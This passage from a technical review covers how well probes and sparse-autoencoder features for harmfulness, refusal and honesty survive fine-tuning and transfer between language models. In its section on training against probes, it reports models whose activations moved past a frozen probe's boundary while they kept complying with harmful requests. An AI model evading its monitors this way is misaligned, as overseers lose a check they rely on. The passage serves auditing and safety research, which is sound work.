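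The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probe distinguished safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, the same task as Tsatsos's probe. Across all updates, it lost 0.05 or more in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for a harmfulness probe trained on other prompts and 57 per cent for one that detects personal information. Duan also tested six fixed layers from early to late in the network, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best. So the auditor can't infer much about her other probes from a good result for one property at one layer.

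In most of the stale cases, the updated model still contained the information the probe needed. Probes retrained on that model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. A less demanding repair needs no labels. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a map from the updated activations back to the original ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it in the part of the study that tested repairs, whereas random rotations and shuffled pairs made performance worse.

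### Thresholds need resetting

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but an auditor who uses the probe as a filter also needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and she sets the threshold at 2.33 so that 1 per cent of these prompts exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but 15 per cent of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold.

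Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured shifts of this kind between public releases. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, was between Mistral-7B and its chat version, where AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of that chat model, the shift went the other way. The share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold fell from 74 to 37 per cent, while AUROC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). None of the 18 comparisons would have counted as a failure by Duan's criteria, which use AUROC alone.

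To restore the false-alarm rate, the auditor keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, scores them on the new model, and moves the threshold until 1 per cent exceed it again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair in detail, it brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold is still necessary after realigning the activations. The false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression (a least-squares map with a penalty on large entries) and in 13 of the 27 with a Procrustes map.

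In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), where the update was fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts improved many results but made some worse. The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the filter will handle. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

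A new threshold also can't fix a probe that responds to the wrong thing. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore partly detect the appearance of harm. The Llama probe separated toxic prompts from those that only sound harmful with an AUROC of 0.669, barely better than the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the text.

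### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

If two models have no common ancestor, the auditor needs a map between them before she can reuse her probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, for a total of 30 source-target pairs. They recorded activations at the last token, 60 per cent of the way through each network, and fitted a Procrustes rotation on 600 neutral sentences. They then applied the rotation to the probe's weights, using no labels from the target model.

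Their measure is the share of above-chance AUROC that the moved probe keeps,

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{moved}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5},$$

where the denominator comes from a probe of the same type trained on the target. For properties of the input, the moved probes kept between 94 and 99.5 per cent. These were whether a request is harmful, whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe, and whether a mathematics problem is hard. For recognising true statements, the share was about 86 per cent.

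These high shares make the method look more valuable than it is, because a new probe can match a transferred one with very few labels. On XSTest, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on at most four labelled examples from the target model. On the other tasks, matching it took between 19 and 57 examples. Alpman and Altun advise retraining whenever the original texts are available, and transferring the probe when they are private or lost.

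They also compared the rotation with relative representations (lists of similarities to anchors). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) extends that approach to all layers together and finds that probes usually stay predictive on other models. With probes of the same type, the single-layer rotation's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.19 higher. The relative-representations study also reports that transfer occasionally fails even though the property can still be decoded from the target model. A bad score from a transferred probe is therefore weak evidence that the new model lacks the feature.

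### Why maps with a better fit transfer worse

Alpman and Altun tried several maps more flexible than a rotation, fitted on up to 20,000 sentences. These maps all predicted the source model's activations from the target's better than a rotation did, but transferred the probes less well. In the table, the fit is the average cosine between predicted and actual activations on held-out sentences.

| Map, fitted on 20,000 sentences | Fit | AUROC of moved probes, mean of four tasks | Cosine between the moved probe and the target's own direction |
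|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.76 | 0.877 | 0.13 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Kernel ridge regression (non-linear) | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

The explanation lies in the anchor sentences. Activations on neutral text vary far more along some directions than others, and the strongest quarter of the directions accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. A map can get a good fit by predicting these well and neglecting the rest. Ridge regression does so explicitly. If $\sigma^2$ is the anchors' total squared variation along a direction and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty, it multiplies the least-squares estimate for that direction by

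$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}.$$

This factor is close to one for strong directions and close to zero for weak ones. On average, ridge regression kept 0.88 of the strongest quarter of directions and 0.12 of the weakest quarter.

Probes often depend on the weaker directions. Measured by squared weight, 20 per cent of the truthfulness probe and 40 per cent of the mathematics probe lay outside the strongest quarter of directions. If a probe has weight 0.6 on a strong direction and 0.8 on a weak one, multiplying those weights by 0.88 and 0.12 leaves 0.53 and 0.10, which turns the probe by 43 degrees. A rotation preserves length, so the weak direction keeps its full weight.

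Researchers working on word embeddings had also come to prefer rotations, as had Maystre and colleagues with text embeddings. Whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance, is less useful here than in earlier work. It helped Svendsen and colleagues recognise the same sentence in two models, but in Alpman and Altun's experiments a whitened rotation reduced the average AUROC of moved probes from 0.88 to 0.85. An auditor should therefore choose a map by how well it moves a probe for which she has labels in both models, rather than by how well it matches texts.

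The choice of anchor sentences can matter more than their number. For a probe that detects prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model), a mix of 600 prose, code, dialogue and multilingual texts raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89, while 5,000 sentences of plain prose reached only 0.85.

### Why the difference of means travels best

The type of probe matters as well. A difference-of-means probe uses the vector $\Delta\mu$ between the two class means as its weights. Logistic regression, the usual choice, also takes into account how much the activations vary within each class. Alpman and Altun moved gradually from one extreme to the other with

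$$w(\gamma) = \Big[(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{d}\,I\Big]^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes and $d$ the number of dimensions. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the difference of means. At $\gamma = 0$ it divides by the variance, so it puts large weights on directions where the activations vary little.

Suppose the classes differ by 2 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.2 along another, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each axis separates the classes by one standard deviation. A difference-of-means probe has weights (2, 0.2), so it relies almost entirely on the first axis, and its $d'$ is 1.0. Dividing each weight by the variance along its axis gives (0.5, 5), which uses both axes and raises $d'$ to 1.4. If both probes are then applied to a model where the second axis no longer separates the classes but varies as much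 as before, the difference-of-means probe still has a $d'$ of 1.0, while the other probe falls to 0.7.

As in this example, high-variance directions correspond much better between real models than low-variance directions do. A probe's weights on low-variance directions are also unreliable within a single model. At $\gamma = 0.3$, probes trained on two halves of the same data had a cosine similarity of at most 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference of means. On the 12 pairs tested with different values of $\gamma$, AUROC after transfer rose with $\gamma$ on all four tasks, including from 0.60 to 0.82 for truthfulness. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC of the target's own probes from 0.93 to 0.87 but still improved transfer slightly. An auditor who picks the probe that does best on her current model may therefore pick one that transfers poorly to a later model.

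Logistic regression did better on prompt injection, so the rule has exceptions. The rule also seems to matter mainly between model families, since frozen logistic and difference-of-means probes gave nearly identical results in a study of fine-tunes discussed below.

### Detecting a request and predicting conduct

In all the tasks so far, the label depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every model. Alpman and Altun also trained probes to predict sycophancy, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On this task, logistic probes trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for transferred probes. For difference-of-means probes, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

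Much of that loss comes from differences in how the models behave, not from the map. On the same prompts, two models matched about 78 per cent of the time in whether they gave in to the user. When the researchers left each logistic probe on its original model but scored its predictions against what the other model did, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.70. Mapping the probe lowered it further to 0.62. No alignment method can remove the first drop, because even a perfect map would transfer a prediction about the original model. The study covers only four models and 32 claims, so the exact split between the two sources of loss is uncertain.

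A model's behavior can also change within a lineage while a probe for harmful requests stays accurate. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tunes. Although the fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions, code, and mathematics or medical questions, 84 of the fine-tunes complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

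The researchers applied the probes at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness, and at the last token of the chat template, where they had found refusal. The table gives the median share of the original $d'$ that remained.

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal intact | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
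| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness probe refitted on each fine-tune | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the last token of the request, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, harmful prompts had moved towards the harmless side, and the old threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of them in the models with weakened refusal. Refitting the probe recovered some of the separation, so the loss was partly a change of direction and partly a real reduction. Results from the length probe show that fine-tuning disturbs this token in general. But the harmfulness readings tracked compliance far more closely than the length readings did, with a rank correlation of −0.87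 between the remaining separation and the rise in compliance.

This may also account for some of Duan's stale probes, which used the last token of the formatted prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar contrast in probes for a text's authorship. Probes on the text's own tokens transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss. At the last position, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were trained on the post-trained model.

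An auditor could use the request to monitor what the model receives and the template to estimate how its refusals have changed. The template estimate only ranks fine-tunes of the same model. Some Gemma fine-tunes kept less than half of the separation although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B kept more than half after larger rises. The request reading is imperfect on prompts from other sources, where the fine-tunes with weakened refusal kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation and the probes had been less accurate to begin with. The study is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the change at the template causes the model to comply.

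A model's capability can also decline without a matching change in a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling items from its context fell from 59 to 51 per cent, while a refitted probe for the same information showed no trend. If a dangerous ability disappeared from a model's answers in the same way, the information behind it might still be present in the model.

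### When training targets the probe

In the cases so far, the training did not reward changes that would interfere with the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines the effect of using probe scores as the training signal, rewarding a model for activations that a probe classifies as harmless or honest.

With a frozen probe, the scores improved until the probe classified nearly everything as harmless, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Training had moved their activations across the probe's boundary while changing their behavior much less. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, behavior improved substantially. A reasoning model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. However, the models trained for harmlessness rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted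 the request as innocent or produced broken text.

New probes fitted after training could still detect both properties. For the models trained with updated probes, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. So if a frozen probe stops flagging texts, an auditor should fit a new one on labelled texts before drawing conclusions. If the new probe separates the classes and the old one doesn't, the representation has moved. The auditor then needs to find out whether the developer trained against a similar probe, because ordinary fine-tuning can produce the same pattern.

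### How far a stable score supports a claim of safety

A frozen probe and a refitted one answer different questions, and the auditor learns most by using both.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes | Separates them equally well | The successor represents the property along much the same direction | Reset the threshold, then test conduct separately |
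| Separates them less well | Separates them well | The direction has moved, through ordinary training or training against the probe | Realign or replace the old probe, and ask how the developer used probes |
| Separates them less well | Also separates them less well | The information is weaker, or has moved to another layer or position, or is no longer linear | Try other layers, positions and non-linear probes |

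Even in the first row's case, the auditor can conclude only that her input filter still works on requests like those she tested. The successor may comply with those requests, as the fine-tune with 92 per cent compliance did, and it may have become better at carrying them out.

A harmfulness probe on requests is also unsuited to detecting emergent misalignment. A model with this problem may give malicious answers to innocent questions, and the probe would correctly classify those questions as harmless. To detect the misalignment, she would have to score the model's answers as well as the prompts, or track directions for the model's own traits, as in trait-space monitoring.

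## Whether fine-tuning creates new features or reuses old ones

Fine-tuning may create new features or mostly change when and how strongly old ones fire, and this affects whether base-model coordinates are enough to track a dangerous change. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent is an old feature that grew stronger. The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 may be new directions.

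Every direction exists in the activation space from the start, so whether a feature is new depends on what it means for the base model to have it. It could mean that the base model's activations vary along the feature's direction on some kind of text, or that adding the direction changes the model's output in the expected way. A feature might meet only one of these criteria.

### Base dictionaries applied to chat models

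The case for reuse began with a 2024 experiment that Tsatsos summarises. Researchers trained an SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B, then used its reconstructions in place of the chat version's activations at one layer. The chat model kept 98.85 per cent of its ability to predict text, compared with 99.01 per cent when they used an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The first Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was an exception, because its base SAE reconstructed the chat activations poorly. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference in weights between its base and chat versions.

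The two Mistral scores look closer than they are, because a score of zero means deleting the layer's activations altogether. The base SAE lost 1.15 per cent and the other SAE lost 0.99 per cent, so the base SAE lost about 16 per cent more.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, changing the text and the model one at a time. Switching from pretraining text to chat transcripts raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Switching from the base to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, also report that SAE features stay stable through the post-training of diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over several steps.

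A good average reconstruction doesn't rule out a new feature, though. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for a Gemma model with versions trained further on chat transcripts. The two gave similar prediction losses, but the base SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat versions. Squaring the cosines gives the share of the direction captured, so the base SAEs missed about 26 per cent of it and the chat versions about 4 per cent.

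*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found a wider gap in models adapted through their prompts instead of their weights. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by at most 0.014. Yet the SAE recovered only 42 to 62 per cent of the change that the adaptation made to the activations, and the rest could include new features.

### Old features firing in different places

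Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire. They examined tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. The SAE's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The SAE therefore captured much of the change, but the remaining error is large enough to contain new features.

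Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 latents that fired most strongly on harmful requests relative to harmless ones in the chat model, and fitted a weighted sum of their directions to the refusal direction. Removing this sum from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. When they used the base model's activations to select the latents instead, removing the sum left about 70 per cent of answers safe. The two sets of 64 latents had only 5 in common.

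This is good evidence that old directions contribute to refusal, but it doesn't show that they account for all of it. The weighted sum had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured 26 per cent of that direction's squared length. The two models also received differently formatted prompts, because the base model has no chat template. Some latents may have fired only in the chat model because of the template. Running the base model on the same template would separate the effect of the template from that of fine-tuning.

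Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tracked similar changes during training. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, already a chat model, on textual inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using tools, and encoded the activations with a frozen SAE. After 2,000 examples of textual inference, the activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the cosine similarity between the SAE latent activations before and after training had dropped to 0.56. For refusal training, the figures were 0.98 and 0.71.

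A high cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the features are the same, because a large constant part can hide the change. Suppose every activation has such a constant part, and fine-tuning replaces one feature with another, so that the activation (10, 2, 0) becomes (10, 0, 2). The cosine between these vectors is 100/104 = 0.96. An SAE can absorb the constant part in its offset, which leaves latent strengths of (2, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 2) after. The cosine between these is 0.

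Latents can also exaggerate a change. If a latent fires only when its input is above 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches it off completely. Chopra didn't compare the drop in similarity with the effect of random changes of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from such borderline cases.

Chopra pushed the starting model's activations along the main directions of change to find out which latents switch on or off. Some of the affected latents had no obvious link to the task. For example, four of the ten listed for the late layer after training on textual inference concerned computer code. For refusal training, Chopra lists 30 affected latents in the early layer and 10 in the late one. Chopra lists ten latents for each selected direction, so these counts show only that three directions were selected in the early layer and one in the late layer. Chopra nevertheless concludes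 from them that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, acts mostly on early layers.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics had a more concentrated effect, with most of the shift in a small subset of latents. Chopra's study used frozen SAEs, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning also created new directions.

### Reasoning models that learn when to use old abilities

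Venhoff and colleagues tested reuse more directly by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They used a very small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the base model take that kind of step.

They then had the base model write the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. This hybrid wrote the next token directly when the two models agreed on it. When they disagreed, the SAE classified the reasoning model's current step, and the hybrid added the matching vector to the base model's activations. Neither model's weights changed. If the hybrid solves problems that the base model can't, the base model must already be able to carry out the steps and lack only the ability to tell when to use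 them.

The result depended on how the reasoning model was trained. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
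| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11 per cent of the gap. That figure seems to include QwQ, since the published results for the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. For the two smallest of these four models, the hybrid was no better than the base model.

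Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning confirmed that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap, while choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20 to 28 per cent. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

In the first version of the study, posted in October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported a recovery of up to 91 per cent and concluded that reasoning models in general use abilities their base models already have. The 2026 revision covers more models and limits this conclusion to models trained with reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, which can only draw on what the model can already do, whereas distillation trains it to imitate a teacher that may reason differently.

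Even for reinforcement learning, the result doesn't mean the base model could reason this well unaided, because the hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token. The low recovery after distillation may mean that distillation taught new kinds of step or, as the researchers acknowledge, that they failed to find the right vectors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* supports the second explanation. In its crosscoder analysis, supervised fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model has.

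Two other findings fit the idea that reasoning models learn when to act. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that about 8 per cent of words account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model, and that these tend to be early planning decisions. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed a model's activations. Their cosine with the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A cosine of 0.9998 still means a change of at least 2 per cent of the activation's length, which is small but could grow over a long answer.

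### Candidates for new directions

A language model that learns to process images is a harder test for reuse, because its base model has never received images. Batra and colleagues selected image-responsive latents from the quarter of latents that had turned most. The selected latents made up about 5, 13 and 20 per cent of all latents in three model families. These percentages don't measure how much was new, because the size of the quarter was fixed in advance. Because of the warm start, each selected latent also began as an existing one, so training may have redirected features instead of adding them.

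The selected latents affected behaviour. Removing the direction of one of the top spatial latents lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation, such as "left of" or "behind", by 6 to 31 percentage points. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points.

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that LoRA fine-tuning creates directions that base dictionaries lack. K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on ordinary instructions, trained SAEs on the resulting difference in activations, and compared each SAE direction with the closest of 16,384 directions in a published base dictionary. The average cosine was 0.07, almost exactly what random directions would give. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$, and the largest of 16,384 such cosines is typically about four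 standard deviations, or 0.07. SAE directions that had barely moved from their random initialization would therefore give the same result.

The chat-only latents from crosscoders are better candidates, since many of them have a clear meaning.

### Old features connected in a new way

Training can also change a model's abilities without changing its list of features. Suppose feature A is active when the model has recognised a security flaw in some code, and feature B when the user wants a working program. Feature C, in a later layer, makes the model write attack code, and in the base model neither A nor B has any effect on it. Fine-tuning then changes the weights between the two layers so that

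$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. C now fires when A and B are active together, and the model can turn a flaw it has spotted into an attack.

All three directions existed before fine-tuning, and A and B have the same strengths as before on every prompt, so a tracker at their layer would show no change. A tracker at the later layer could show C active more often, but the change might be hard to notice in C's average strength. If A and B are each active on 10 per cent of the auditor's prompts, independently of each other, both are active together on 1 per cent, and the mean strength of C rises by only 0.01.

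To find the new connection, the auditor has to intervene. She can switch A and B on and off in every combination, in both models, and compute

$$I = c(1,1) - c(1,0) - c(0,1) + c(0,0).$$

In the example, $I$ is 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tune. If the effects of A and B on C simply added, $I$ would be 0 in both. Computing $I$ works for a suspected pair of features but not for a search over all pairs, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains over 500 million of them.

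A broader test is to run the base model up to the layer where A and B appear, then pass its activations to the fine-tune's remaining layers. If the new behaviour appears, the change that produces it lies in the later layers' weights, not in the features they receive. Combining the fine-tune's early layers with the base model's later ones should then not produce the behaviour. Both tests need the two models to share coordinates.

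Batra and colleagues provide some evidence that connections change. They took ten spatial latents in PaliGemma 2 and removed the same directions from two checkpoints, one before instruction tuning and one after. Both could already process images. Removal lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 3 percentage points before instruction tuning and 12 points after. For "right side of", the loss grew from 2 to 31 points.

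The simplest explanation is that later layers came to rely more on these directions. The features could also have become stronger, and a checkpoint that answers spatial questions poorly has less accuracy to lose. Choosing latents for their large effect on the tuned model exaggerates the contrast.

Refusal may work similarly. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a version that adds written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To locate the computation behind refusal, they swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one layer or component at a time, and measured the effect.

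Swapping activations in the first layer had a positive effect in all but one case. The researchers take this as a sign that the concept of harm comes from pretraining. Computation in later layers depended on the fine-tuning method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component with the largest effect was an attention head after ordinary fine-tuning and an MLP block after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

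These differences may not all come from the training method. ORPO used a smaller and partly different set of prompts, and the researchers used only one random seed. In Gemma, component rankings after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts. Still, if a developer changes its refusal training, an auditor should expect to have to locate the refusal direction again, even if her harmfulness probe still works.

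### How the answer depends on the type of training

Neither reuse nor novelty describes all fine-tuning.

| Training | Best-supported account | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow harmful fine-tuning | Old persona features become stronger | The dictionaries came from the original models, so new features would have had no latents |
| Chat and refusal training | Old features fire in different places, and later layers use them differently | Base dictionaries miss part of the refusal direction |
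| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | The model learns when to use abilities it already has | The hybrids left a quarter of the gap unexplained |
| Distillation from a stronger reasoner | Some kinds of reasoning step are new or substantially altered | Crosscoder evidence points to reuse |
| Learning to process images | Old features turn towards visual content and gain influence | The selection rule limits how much change the method can show |

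The account of distillation is the least certain of the five. It also matters a great deal to an auditor, because a distilled model can pick up abilities from a teacher she has never examined. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes worked on distilled models despite a rotation of about 30 degrees, but they test for a concept the base model already had, so their success is not evidence about abilities that came from the teacher.

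### Dangerous capabilities

Most of the safety evidence concerns tendencies such as refusing requests, adopting a villainous persona or giving bad advice. Reuse is unsurprising here because pretraining text already contains plenty of villains, sarcasm and refusals. Fine-tuning only has to make the model show one of these tendencies more often.

The evidence on capabilities comes mostly from mathematics and questions about images. Fine-tuning had a lot to reuse in mathematics, since Qwen2.5-32B solved 61 per cent of MATH500 before any reasoning training. None of these experiments tested whether a model could learn to write a working exploit or plan the synthesis of a toxin when the base model almost always fails at the task. Such a capability could need new features, or it could come from a long chain of new connections like the one between A, B and C.

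Training length may also matter. In Du and colleagues' study, the model's mathematical ability improved substantially only late in training, so experiments that stop early may overstate how much training reuses existing features.

The hybrid method could test this. An auditor would choose harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, keeping only problems that the fine-tuned model solves and the base model fails even in hundreds of attempts. If a few steering vectors let the base model solve them, it largely had the capability already. If they don't, the auditor can splice the two models at different layers to find where the missing computation happens, and train a new dictionary there.
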